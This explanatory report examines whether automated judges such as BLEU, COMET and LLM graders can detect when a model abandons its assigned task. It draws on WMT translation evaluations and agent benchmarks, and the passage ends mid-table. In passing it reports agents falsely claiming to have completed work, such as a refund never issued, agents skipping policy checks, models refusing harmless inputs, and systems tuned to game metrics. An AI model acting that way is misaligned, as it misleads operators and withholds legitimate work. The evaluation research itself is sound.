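# Can automated judges reliably detect when a model abandoned its assigned task?

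## What task abandonment is and how automated judges score a model's work

Task abandonment occurs when an AI model stops pursuing its assigned task and delivers something else. For example, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, found that language models asked to translate questions sometimes answered them instead. The English reference for one item reads "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A good translation would be "What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness?" The failed output was "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive," which is fluent English but not a translation of the question. BLEU, then the field's most common automatic score, gave the good translation 23 points and the answer 39.

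BLEU rewards runs of words that an output shares with a human reference translation. Three of the six four-word runs in the answer also occur in the reference, compared with two of the seven in the good translation. The models in that study, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but their results still raise the question of whether a program that grades a model's work gives a lower grade when the model has abandoned its task. This report calls such a program an automated judge, whether it is a formula, a trained scorer or another language model.

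### Five forms of abandonment

Abandonment is different from poor work. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of poor work in which the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and scores 25%. The translation gets both the speaker and the language wrong, but it is plainly an attempt at the sentence, and an editor could fix it in a few keystrokes, whereas the remark about Australian films contains nothing an editor could fix.

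A model can leave its task in at least five ways:

- It returns nothing, such as an empty line where a translated sentence should be.
- It refuses or hands the work over. A customer-service agent writes "transferring you to a human agent" and stops.
- It does a different task, like the model that answered the question about banned films.
- It starts faithfully and drifts away, say by translating two paragraphs of a contract and summarising the other ten.
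- It stops early and claims to have finished. An airline agent tells a customer that a refund of $686 is on its way, and the database holds no record of one.

Empty output and refusal are usually easy to recognize from the output alone. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined eight language models' entries to the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and found both. Some models declined to translate passages that looked harmful or copyrighted. Others declined web addresses, emojis and snippets of code, where there was arguably nothing to translate. Most gave a reason, but Phi-3-Medium and Aya23 returned empty strings. Several models also added notes or alternative translations. This complicates scoring, but it isn't abandonment, because the translation is there.

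Even a visible refusal can confuse human raters. They mostly labeled the German outputs that contained refusals or commentary as "addition", "omission" or "non-translation", which carry penalties ranging from 5 to 25 points. A refusal is also not always a fault. An agent that cannot apply a discount and passes the customer to a colleague has failed honestly, and its operator knows that the discount was not applied.

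The other forms are harder to spot. When a model answers a text instead of translating it, the output reads well to anyone who does not compare it with the source. A reader who checks only the opening will miss drift. When a model falsely claims to have finished, the only evidence against the claim is the state of some database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this mismatch false success. Agents also quit without claiming anything. On AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in personal apps such as email and payments, Advani set aside 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped mid-task and recorded neither success nor failure. These runs are the same form of abandonment as the empty line.

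### How the judges work

The oldest kind of judge counts overlap with a human translation, the reference. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced, takes all the runs of one, two, three and four words in a system's output and works out what share of each also occurs in the reference. With those shares written p₁ to p₄, the usual form of the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

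where BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, r being the length of the reference and c that of the output. Without this factor, a system could score well by printing only the few words it was sure of. A later metric, chrF, compares runs of characters, so that "offensiveness" earns partial credit against "offensive". Both formulas take in two strings, the output and the reference. The source text never enters the calculation, and neither does the instruction to translate.

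Trained scorers replace counting with a neural network fitted to human ratings. The best known is COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*. A multilingual language model, the encoder, first converts the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers called embeddings, arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together even across languages. COMET averages these into one vector per text: s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference. It then builds a longer vector,

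x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

in which ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the bars take absolute differences. The products and differences bring out where the output departs from the source and the reference. A small network, the regression head, turns x into a single score, and training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between that score and the one human raters gave.

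Unlike BLEU, COMET takes the source text as input, but it is given no statement of the task. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that there is no explicit way to specify which language the output should be in. COMET's scores also depend on its training data, which are mostly real translations, good and bad. Zouhar and colleagues think it likely that the data included no empty translations with the rating of zero that a human would give them.

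Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference, so it can be used on live traffic, where nobody has translated the text beforehand. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) presents a QE model that encodes the source and the output together as one sequence, and a regression head again produces the score. Removing the reference also removes the last clue to the language the user wanted. Some newer scorers restore that clue. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scorer whose input includes the names of both languages, partly so that it can recognise when leaving text untranslated is appropriate.

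An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with a grading prompt. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) showed that GPT-3.5 and larger models could judge translations without worked examples. The prompt, reproduced in *When LLMs Struggle* (2025), names the two languages, gives the source and the translation, and asks for a score from 0, "no meaning preserved", to 100, "perfect meaning and grammar". *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) instead gave GPT-4 three worked examples and had it mark the faulty parts of the text. An LLM judge can therefore receive something close to the assignment, unlike the formulas and the standard COMET models. However, the 0-to-100 prompt calls the text a "translation" before the judge reads it, so the judge has to work out for itself that the text might be something else.

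A judge assessing an agent reads its trajectory, which is the record of the user's requests, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies. Advani's judges returned a yes or no on whether the agent had completed the task, plus a confidence level. A judge of this kind sees only the transcript, so it cannot, for example, check an airline's database for a refund.

In tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, the end-state check is a program that compares the final state of the environment with a specification written in advance. It awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The agent's prose doesn't affect the score, so researchers use such checks as the ground truth for grading other judges.

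These checks also have gaps. The agent that admitted defeat and the one that announced a refund it never made both get a reward of 0, so telling them apart requires also reading the agent's closing message. The check doesn't cover how the agent got there either. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found violations of procedure, such as skipped policy checks, in 27 to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had counted as successes. Somebody also has to write the specification, which is feasible for a refund but much less so for an essay or a research plan.

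### How researchers test the judges

Most tests of translation judges start from human ratings, which WMT has gathered under several protocols. In direct assessment (DA), mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and its severity, and the score is calculated from penalty points, generally 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The 2023 round included a 25-point penalty for a "non-translation", so raters could at least record abandonment under this protocol. Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two methods by having raters mark the errors and then choose a score themselves on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

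The usual test of a judge is how well it agrees with these ratings, at two levels. System-level agreement measures whether the judge and the humans prefer the same one of two translation systems, based on average scores. Segment-level agreement measures whether they agree about individual pieces of text. The results can differ a great deal. Across the 14 language pairs with references in the 2025 round, GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 0.849 at system level, the best result of all, but 0.489 at segment level. The much simpler chrF scored 0.789 at system level and 0.554 at segment level.

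Abandonment happens in single outputs, so the segment-level figure is the more relevant of the two. But that figure is an average over mostly ordinary translations. If one output in five hundred is a refusal, a judge could score every refusal wrongly and its overall agreement would barely fall.

Challenge sets get around this by using items built to expose one particular weakness, so a whole test can focus on a rare failure. At WMT26 (2026), the latest edition, teams called Breakers wrote difficult examples, the judges' developers ran their systems on these without treating them specially, and the Breakers then analysed the scores. WMT26 also added a yes-or-no task in which the judge must decide whether a translation is free of errors.

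The judge acts as a detector in that new task, so its performance needs different measures. Suppose a judge scores ten outputs from 0 to 100. The model abandoned the task in two of them, which score 30 and 78. The eight sound outputs score 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 88, 90 and 95. Prevalence, the share of cases with the failure, is 20%.

An operator who flags every output scoring below 65 flags two, the 30 and the 60, for a flag rate of 20%. Recall (the share of abandoned outputs that are flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are correct) are both 50%. Raising the threshold to 79 catches both abandoned outputs, so recall rises to 100%, but it produces five flags in total, so precision falls to 40%.

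AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen abandoned output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. It measures the judge's ranking without fixing a threshold. Two abandoned and eight sound outputs make 16 pairs. The abandoned output that scored 30 is below all eight sound outputs, and the one that scored 78 is below five, so the judge orders 13 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common abandonment is.

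*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) used data from 2023 to measure how well judges separate translations with any error from those with none. COMETKiwi scored between 0.66 and 0.81, depending on the language pair and the translation system, and GEMBA-MQM between 0.69 and 0.83. Both did worst on the output of the strongest translation systems, where the remaining errors are presumably subtler. These figures cover errors of every kind, most of them small. How well judges detect missing translations has to be tested separately, since a missing translation may be far easier to detect than a misplaced comma.

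### Why translation is a useful test bed

Translation suits such tests because the assignment is short and hard to misread. People seldom disagree about whether a text is a translation, even if they disagree about whether it is elegant.

Human ratings are also plentiful. The DA ratings from 2017 to 2019 cover 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs, and WMT has collected more every year since. Few other tasks have nearly as many human ratings for checking whether a judge agrees with people.

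Researchers can also easily create failures on purpose. Zouhar and colleagues replaced real translations with empty lines, output in the wrong language, and fluent but unrelated sentences, then compared the scores. Because the researchers made the substitutions themselves, they knew which items were failures. Juraska and colleagues added artificial examples of missing content and unrelated text to the training data, because ordinary WMT data contain too few for a scorer to learn from.

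Translation tasks cannot easily provide examples of a model falsely claiming to have finished, because the translated text is the whole of the work and there is no separate report that could be untrue. An agent that books flights or issues refunds does its work where the reader of its closing message may never look, so testing whether judges catch its false claims requires benchmarks backed by a database.

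## Three views on whether automated judges can be relied on

People who build and use automated judges disagree about how far to trust them to detect when a model has abandoned its task. Some expect any capable judge to notice. Others, many of whom build challenge sets, suspect that judges are weak at exactly this and that the usual tests fail to reveal it. A third group would use simpler tools instead of general judges. The same evidence often supports more than one view. The main example is the 2025 WMT shared task, which compared 48 judges on 16 language pairs.

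### A capable judge can tell

The optimistic view is that abandoning a task is a large error and so should be easy to detect. If a judge can choose between two good translations, which requires a detailed knowledge of both languages, it should also be able to recognise that a text isn't a translation at all. LLM judges have a further advantage because an operator can state the assignment in the prompt.

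GEMBA and TASER are judges of this type. The GEMBA family began with Kocmi and Federmann's 0-to-100 prompt. Its 2025 version, GEMBA-v2, runs on GPT-4.1 mini and needs no reference. *TASER* (Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Its prompt names the two languages, supplies the source, the translation and optionally a reference, and specifies what to look for. Looser prompts gave worse results. On the WMT24 data, TASER without a reference scored 0.872 at ranking translation systems, against 0.861 for the best trained metric and 0.663 for BLEU. The prompt alone may explain some of that lead, and OpenAI may have trained o3 on the WMT24 data, as Maheswaran and colleagues warn.

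These figures are soft pairwise accuracy scores. For each pair of translation systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value, which is close to 0 if the ratings clearly favour the first system and close to 1 if they clearly favour the second. The same test on the judge's scores gives a second p-value. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 give a score of 0.72. The final score is the average over all pairs.

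LLM judges also led the 2025 shared task on this measure. Lavie and colleagues ran 12 general-purpose language models with a standard prompt alongside nine baselines and 27 entries from research teams. GPT-4.1 scored highest (0.849), followed by TASER with a reference (0.846), then Claude 4 and TASER without a reference (0.833 each). GEMBA-v2 scored 0.811. COMET-22 scored only 0.709, even though, unlike GPT-4.1, it had a human translation to work from.

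LLM judges were also less affected by gaming. Some developers tune their translation systems to score well on a known metric, which makes that metric a poor measure of those systems. When the organisers removed the translation systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's changed little, from 0.849 to 0.840. This may mean that general models are harder to game, or only that few developers had yet tuned their systems to score well with them.

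In a 2025 analysis, Lavie and colleagues tested how well automated judges detect gross translation failures. Some systems had produced the wrong variety of a language or the wrong script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if a human rater gave it less than 10 points out of 100. They measured how well each judge's scores identified these translations using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 scores averaged over six target languages.

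| F1 for catastrophic translations, by target language | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 86% | 78% | 46% | 13% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 61% | 49% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 54% | 15% |
| COMET-22 | 42% | 30% | 44% | 12% |
| chrF | 17% | 36% | 41% | 9% |

On Icelandic and Russian, the two LLM judges beat the second human. On Serbian, where the wrong script was a common fault, they came much closer to the human than the older metrics did. These figures somewhat overstate the judges' reliability, because the organisers used the human ratings to pick each judge's best threshold, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. The Egyptian Arabic results are better still, but they are weak evidence that the judges are reliable. GPT-4.1 scored 84% there, but a baseline deliberately given only the source text, without the translation,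 scored 76%. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that flagging nearly everything was a good strategy.

*Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence that an LLM judge can use a stated assignment. Its judge, TransRubric, takes the user's translation instruction as an input and marks failures to follow it as a separate type of error. On 5,000 real-world texts, it found such failures in 16.5% of outputs from Tencent's previous translation model and 9.8% from the new one. Tencent's team attributes the drop mainly to the new model no longer completing or extending the source text on its own. Such additions are a mild form of doing a different task, and the judge flagged them. Nobody reports checking those flags by hand, so the number of cases it missed is unknown.

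TransRubric was also more consistent than people. When ten annotators scored the same translation, their scores had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for ten runs of the judge. TransRubric agreed with an expert gold standard about which of two translations was better in 59.9% of cases, while the average annotator agreed in 54.7%. Consistency is less useful for detecting abandonment than for scoring ordinary quality, though, because a consistent judge with a blind spot will repeat the same mistake every time.

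The optimists' last argument is that LLM judges are improving. In 2025 they led at ranking systems but trailed on individual segments. In the score-prediction results that Zheng and colleagues reproduce from the WMT26 findings, published in October 2026, they led on both.

| Judge | 2025 system | 2025 segment | 2026 system | 2026 segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general LLM (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
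| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Only comparisons within a column are reliable. The 2025 figures average 14 language pairs and the 2026 figures average eight. The segment-level measure also changed. The new one correlates differences between the judge's scores with differences between the human scores, so it accounts for the size of a gap as well as its direction. WMT (2026) also adopted a new annotation protocol and replaced from-scratch reference translations with post-edited or synthetic ones. Better models probably explain part of the reversal, but these numbers don't show how much.

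Not every LLM judge is good, either. Zheng and colleagues write that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly beat conventional metrics, but in their table, one that runs on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 at segment level, below chrF.

### Judges have learned what good work looks like

Sceptics accept most of these results but deny that they settle the matter. They argue that a judge's record on ordinary translations is evidence only about ordinary translations. Trained scorers saw almost nothing but genuine attempts at the task, and WMT has typically tested new metrics on the output of fairly strong systems, so this process would not expose a judge that gives a refusal 70 points. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, a 2026 study of how to shrink translation models, holds more generally that no translation metric is uniformly reliable across models and kinds of output, and it falls back on human rankings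 when its metrics disagree.

The segment-level results of 2025 gave this view unexpected support. That year's measure was how often the judge and the human rater preferred the same translation, or agreed on a tie, across all pairs of translations of each source text. Many judges give finely graded scores that seldom match exactly, so the organisers chose a margin for each judge below which two scores counted as equal. The three highest scorers were YiSi-1 (0.558), chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553). All three compare the output with a reference, YiSi-1 and BERTScore by using embeddings from language models, and none was trained on human ratings. Claude 4 scored 0.352, although it was second only to GPT-4.1 among the general models at ranking systems.

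Sentinel-cand, an obscure baseline in the same list, may matter more here. It receives only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it cannot check whether the output translates the right text. The organisers include it to detect tests that reward the wrong thing. It scored 0.494 at segment level, marginally above GPT-4.1's 0.489. A judge can evidently reach a middling score on this test by looking only at the output, and such a judge would miss a fluent answer to the wrong task.

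Lavie and colleagues called the strength of the simple metrics surprising and only partly explained it, pointing to harder and longer source texts, fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of languages. Simple metrics also depend heavily on good reference translations. At system level, YiSi-1 and chrF scored about 0.15 lower on language pairs with poor references than on those with good ones. After the 2026 results, sceptics can no longer cite the segment-level ranking as a weakness of LLM judges. Their underlying argument still holds, because the score of 0.736 is an average over mostly ordinary work.

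Their other exhibit from 2025 is error location. In this task a judge marks the exact stretch of text that is wrong and labels the error major or minor. The organisers compared the marks with a human's, character by character. Precision and recall therefore count marked characters, with the human's marks taken as correct. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a human marks a ten-character word and the judge marks a twenty-character phrase containing it, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. The judge gets half credit for marking the right location with the wrong severity. The organisers pooled the characters within each language pair, so one entirely wrong paragraph counts as much as dozens of wrong words.

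The best submission, GemSpanEval, averaged 13.5%. It is a 27-billion-parameter model that Juraska and colleagues trained on earlier WMT error annotations. Lavie and colleagues report that a second human rater averaged 47.5%, but that rater covered only 14 of the 16 language pairs. On those 14, GemSpanEval averaged 13.0%. The second human's 14 listed scores have an unweighted mean of 40.0%, so the published 47.5% must be weighted differently. Both human averages are at least three times GemSpanEval's average on the same 14 pairs.

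The average hides a pattern that bears on abandonment. Where errors were small and scattered, two humans hardly agreed with each other. The second human scored 12.0% on English to Japanese and 12.3% on English to Chinese, and one submission, AIP, came close with 10.1% and 8.9%. Some of the largest gaps opened where whole segments had failed:

| Translation from English into | Second human | GemSpanEval | AIP |
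|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 93.4% | 35.4% | 28.3% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.0% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| Serbian | 60.0% | 18.2% | 10.9% |
| Japanese | 12.0% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| Chinese | 12.3% | 6.1% | 8.9% |

In translations into Maasai and Egyptian Arabic, human raters often marked the entire segment as an error, in the Arabic case because it was in the wrong dialect. The judges did not. They may have failed to recognise gross errors, or they may have been following the AIP team's instruction to mark only the smallest faulty piece of text. A model doing so might recognise that a paragraph is worthless and still mark only three words of it. The catastrophic-translation results give some support to the second explanation, since GPT-4.1's overall scores identified bad Serbian output fairly well. Character-level F1 is therefore weak evidence that judges miss abandonment, but good evidence that they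 can't reliably point to what went wrong.

The sceptics' best evidence may be a less formal episode from the same round, in which the translation competition's organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems' output human raters would see. Systems that wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script got through because the filter flagged no major issues. That year's challenge sets also showed that judges could be misled by fluent but irrelevant content and were unstable on corner cases.

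### A general judge is the wrong tool

Advocates of narrow checks think much of this dispute is avoidable because most forms of abandonment leave a specific trace. An empty output has length zero. Serbian in Latin letters contains no Cyrillic characters, which one line of code can confirm. A refund that an agent never made has no row in the database. These checks take little compute and give the same answer every time, and their error rates are easy to measure because each tests for only one thing.

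A general judge, in contrast, gives a single overall score. An operator who sees a 62 can't tell whether the translation was clumsy throughout or excellent for two paragraphs and missing after that. A judge that reads an agent's transcript also relies partly on the agent's own account of its work, which it can avoid by inspecting the result instead.

Some developers of general judges already work this way in part. Zheng and colleagues score empty translations 0 by rule, for both TransRubric and GEMBA, instead of having the model score them. SEGALE-QE, a 2025 entry from Nvidia, first aligns the sentences of the output with those of the source. If a sentence is missing or has no counterpart, the program gives it 25 penalty points, the worst score on the scale, without using the neural scorer. For video game translations, Tencent's team had human evaluators count off-target outputs separately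 from overall quality, since a single one can break the game. Off-target rates ranged from 0.24% to 2.81% across six models.

Small trained detectors are the middle option. They learn one distinction from examples, so they can catch failures that no simple rule describes, and they need far less computing power than a large judge. *How Small Can You Go?* tests whether language models with fewer than two billion parameters can detect errors that change the meaning of an English-to-German translation. One reason to use such small models is that they can run on a phone or an office computer and check confidential text without sending it anywhere. Other researchers have built lightweight detectors for agents' false claims that they completed a task.

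The weakness of this approach is that narrow checks catch only the failures somebody foresaw. The answer about banned films from Sun and Miceli-Barone's study is non-empty, in the right language, about the right length and free of refusal phrases, so it would pass every check mentioned so far except possibly a trained detector. Language checks can also be difficult, since telling Egyptian from Modern Standard Arabic is much harder than telling Cyrillic from Latin letters. Each new check also brings its own false alarms. A general judge at least has a chance of catching failures nobody foresaw.

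### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether judges use the assignment at all. Optimists assume that they do, at least when the prompt contains it. Sentinel-cand's score shows that a judge can do passably on the standard test without the assignment, so that test cannot settle the question. A better experiment would keep the output fixed and change the assignment. A judge that compares the output with the assignment should then change its score.

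The three views also predict that judges will miss different failures. If detection depends on the size of the error, an empty line should be the easiest case and subtle drift the hardest. If it depends on whether the scorer has seen similar failures, a trained scorer might mishandle even an empty line, and a fluent answer to the wrong task would be more dangerous than a garbled translation. Advocates of narrow checks think detection depends on where the evidence is, so they expect judges to do tolerably when the output itself shows the failure and badly when only a database does.

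A better model may correct a judge's misreadings of a text, but it still can't discover the missing refund if it sees only the transcript. More reasoning won't necessarily help either. On the WMT24 data, TASER without a reference scored 0.872 with o3 at low reasoning effort and 0.867 at high, which suggests that something other than thinking time limited its performance, at least for ordinary translations. The subtitle of the WMT26 findings, "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", also gives reason to doubt that size alone would solve the problem.

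Finally, the camps have different error rates in mind when they call a judge reliable. Someone ranking translation systems can tolerate a few badly scored refusals, but someone deciding whether to send out one particular translation cannot. WMT's new task on error-free segments is closer to the second situation. Because the two classes are likely to be very unequal in size, WMT26 scores it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

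MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN are the wrong ones. If a model abandoned 5 of 100 tasks, and a judge catches 4 of them but also raises 6 false alarms, its accuracy is 93%. A judge that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, 95%, but its MCC is 0 by convention, compared with 0.54 for the first judge.

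Even with a sensible measure, someone has to set the threshold. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry for the new task that asks GPT-5.4 for a quality score and converts it into a yes or no. They tuned it on older data, where they counted a translation as error-free if human raters gave it at least 85 points and marked no errors. They could not know whether raters under the new protocol would apply the same standard, so they looked for a prompt whose MCC stayed fairly stable as the threshold changed, even if its peak MCC was slightly lower. An operator trying to detect abandoned tasks faces the same choice with far fewer examples to tune on.

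## Whether judges compare the output with the assignment at all

A judge can detect that a model has abandoned its task only if the judge's score depends on how the output relates to the task. A judge that reads only the output gives "The museum opens at nine" the same score whether or not it correctly translates the German source. If a test includes every output twice, once with its own source and once with a source from another item, the matched and mismatched pairs get identical scores, so this judge's AUROC for detecting the mismatches is exactly 0.5.

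A judge that reads the source may still not compare the output with it. It might rate the fluency of the output and the difficulty of the source separately, then add the two ratings. Shuffling the sources would leave its average score unchanged, because the same numbers would be added in a different order. To detect a mismatch, the judge has to compute something that depends on how the two texts relate, as COMET can with the products and differences of their embeddings. Training determines how much weight those terms get, and it rewards agreement with human ratings whether or not the judge compares the texts.

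### Judges that receive only part of the input

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) built scorers called sentinel metrics to find out how much agreement a scorer can reach without comparing anything. Sentinel-cand, the baseline that did surprisingly well in 2025, receives only the output, sentinel-src only the source, and sentinel-ref only the reference. They trained all three on WMT's human ratings from 2017 to 2022. Sentinel-cand can learn what fluent text looks like, but sentinel-src never receives the translation it is scoring, so it can only learn which sources tend to be translated poorly.

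On the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, sentinel-src nevertheless reached a correlation of 0.540 with the human ratings, ahead of GEMBA-MQM (0.449) and COMET (0.396). This was possible because WMT pooled the translations of all the sources that year, and hard sources get worse translations. For example, human raters might give two translations of a greeting 95 and 93, and two translations of a legal clause 70 and 60. A judge that gives every greeting 90 and every legal clause 65 has a correlation of 0.97 with those ratings, although it gives both translations in each pair the same score.

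Perrella and colleagues then calculated the correlation separately for each source and averaged the results. Sentinel-src fell to zero, as it must, and sentinel-cand fell from 0.580 to 0.201. GEMBA-MQM fell only from 0.449 to 0.434, so it rose from seventh place to joint first. It runs on GPT-4, which had not been fitted to these ratings, so it had less opportunity to learn which sources are hard. This is fairly good evidence that an LLM judge compares the two texts.

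It is less clear that the best trained scorers compare a translation with its source. The scores of XCOMET-Ensemble, the top entry of 2023, correlated at 0.750 with those of sentinel-src but at only 0.650 with human ratings. Perrella and colleagues attribute this resemblance partly to the two scorers' similar designs and training data. But they found that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, while human raters judged many such translations perfect or nearly perfect.

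This matters more for detecting abandonment than for ranking systems, because an operator who flags every output below a fixed score is comparing translations of different sources. If the scores partly reflect how difficult the source is, a faithful translation of a long contract may fall below the threshold while fluent text that doesn't translate a short message stays above it. Calculating agreement separately for each source keeps judges from getting credit for guessing difficulty, but, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge, it also stops testing whether scores are comparable across sources.

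WMT now uses the source-by-source method at segment level. In the 2025 results, sentinel-src ranked low throughout, as a sentinel should, but sentinel-cand had a higher segment-level score than 26 of the 44 other judges in the main table. Lavie and colleagues describe the sentinels as ranking low throughout, which understates sentinel-cand's ranking. The last column below gives each judge's average F1 for detecting catastrophic translations across the six target languages the organisers examined.

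| Judge | Input | System level | Segment level | Catastrophic translations, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source, output | 0.849 | 0.489 | 48.2% |
| COMET-22 | Source, output, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 | 37.5% |
| Sentinel-cand | Output | 0.572 | 0.494 | 38.5% |
| COMETKiwi | Source, output | 0.526 | 0.484 | 44.2% |
| Sentinel-src | Source | 0.509 | 0.193 | 25.8% |

Sentinel-src gives all translations of a source the same score, so it calls every pair a tie, and its 0.193 is the share of pairs that the human rater also scored equally. A judge that ordered every pair at random would get half of the remaining pairs right and score about 0.40. Sentinel-cand's 0.494 is more than half of the way from there to the year's best score, YiSi-1's 0.558. So a judge can achieve most of the best judge's gain over random ordering without checking the output against the task.

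GPT-4.1's slightly lower score doesn't show that it ignored the source. Claude 4's 0.352 is below chance, which suggests a problem with the measure. LLM judges tend to give round numbers, so many of their scores are tied, and the margin that WMT fits to each judge can add ties but can't break them. Perrella and colleagues demonstrated the effect by adding tiny random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores. On data without human ties, the noisy version would have ranked second among the judges they compared, and the original second to last. The choice of measure also affects the sentinels' ranks. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, a 2025 study of such measures, ranked the WMT24 judges in four ways, and the output-only sentinel's rank ranged from 6th to 16th.

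The column for catastrophic translations is more relevant to abandonment. There, sentinel-cand narrowly beat COMET-22 and also beat two LLM judges that ran without references, GEMBA-v2 (34.0%) and TASER (33.5%). Garbled text and mixed languages presumably look odd even to a judge that can't see the source. A fluent answer to the wrong task would not, so some of the success at finding catastrophic translations wouldn't carry over to finding such answers. COMETKiwi clearly beat sentinel-cand in this column despite losing to it in the other two, so seeing the source apparently helped it detect gross failures.

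### Quality estimation from half a sentence pair

Researchers had found the same weakness in earlier quality estimation models. In *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) trained models to predict how much of a translation a professional editor had changed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. For each of eight datasets from 2018 and 2019, they used multilingual BERT, an early language model, to train one version on both the source and the translation, one on the source alone and one on the translation alone.

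The translation-only versions reached at least 90% of the full model's correlation on five of the eight test sets. In one case, English to German with an older statistical translation system, the source added nothing. The source-only versions reached 62% to 95%.

Repetitive vocabulary was part of the explanation. The English-to-German texts came from software manuals, full of near-identical instructions to click on one thing to reach another. About 37% of the German sentences contained a double quotation mark, and 74% of those needed little or no editing, so a model could score well by looking for quotation marks. The data also contained few bad translations, so a model lost little by never predicting one. On the 2019 English-to-German test set, 15.8% of translations had an edit score above 0.3, and the full model predicted a score above 0.3 for only 14.5% of those. As a detector at that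 threshold, it would have missed about six in seven bad translations.

A high score from partial input proves that a model could pass the test without comparing the texts, but not that the full model failed to compare them. Sun and colleagues therefore tested this more directly by shuffling the sources, so that each translation was paired with a sentence it didn't translate. They set the correct score for every shuffled pair to 1, meaning that the translation needed a complete rewrite. The models' correlations with the correct scores, which had ranged from 0.42 to 0.70, fell to between −0.04 and 0.05. Sun and colleagues concluded that the models gave fluent translations good scores whether or not they matched the source.

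The design is right, but the reported figures are hard to interpret. A correlation is undefined when all the correct scores are the same, and the paper doesn't explain what else went into the calculation. The average score before and after shuffling would have been more informative.

Newer models have replaced these. Sun and colleagues responded to their findings by collecting a new dataset, with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of six language pairs, more bad translations, and DA ratings. An extended version later became part of the training data for COMET-22 and COMETKiwi. But the underlying problem remained in 2025, when COMETKiwi still scored below an output-only judge on the main tests.

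### COMET's weakness on numbers and names

Even a judge that compares the texts may do so coarsely. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this by letting COMET choose translations and examining what it chose. For each source, a translation model produced 100 candidates at random. COMET then scored each candidate h with every candidate h′ in turn serving as the reference, and the winner was the one with the highest average:

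chosen output = the h that maximises (1/100) × Σ COMET(source, h, h′)

This procedure is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. COMET picks from many candidates, some of them poor, so there are many chances for it to pick one whose errors it under-penalises.

In one example, a German sentence about a musician leaving his band in 1970 was translated with the year 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich checked number mismatches by hand across about 2,000 sentences, half translated from German to English and half from English to German. Selecting translations with BLEU or a version of chrF left about 4.5% of the numbers wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 COMET model and 16.6% for a 2021 model trained on MQM ratings.

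They then measured the weakness directly by making one change at a time to a human translation and recording how far the 2020 model's average score fell.

| Change to the human translation | Drop, German to English | Drop, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Another number in place of one number | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Another name in place of one name | 0.122 | 0.103 |
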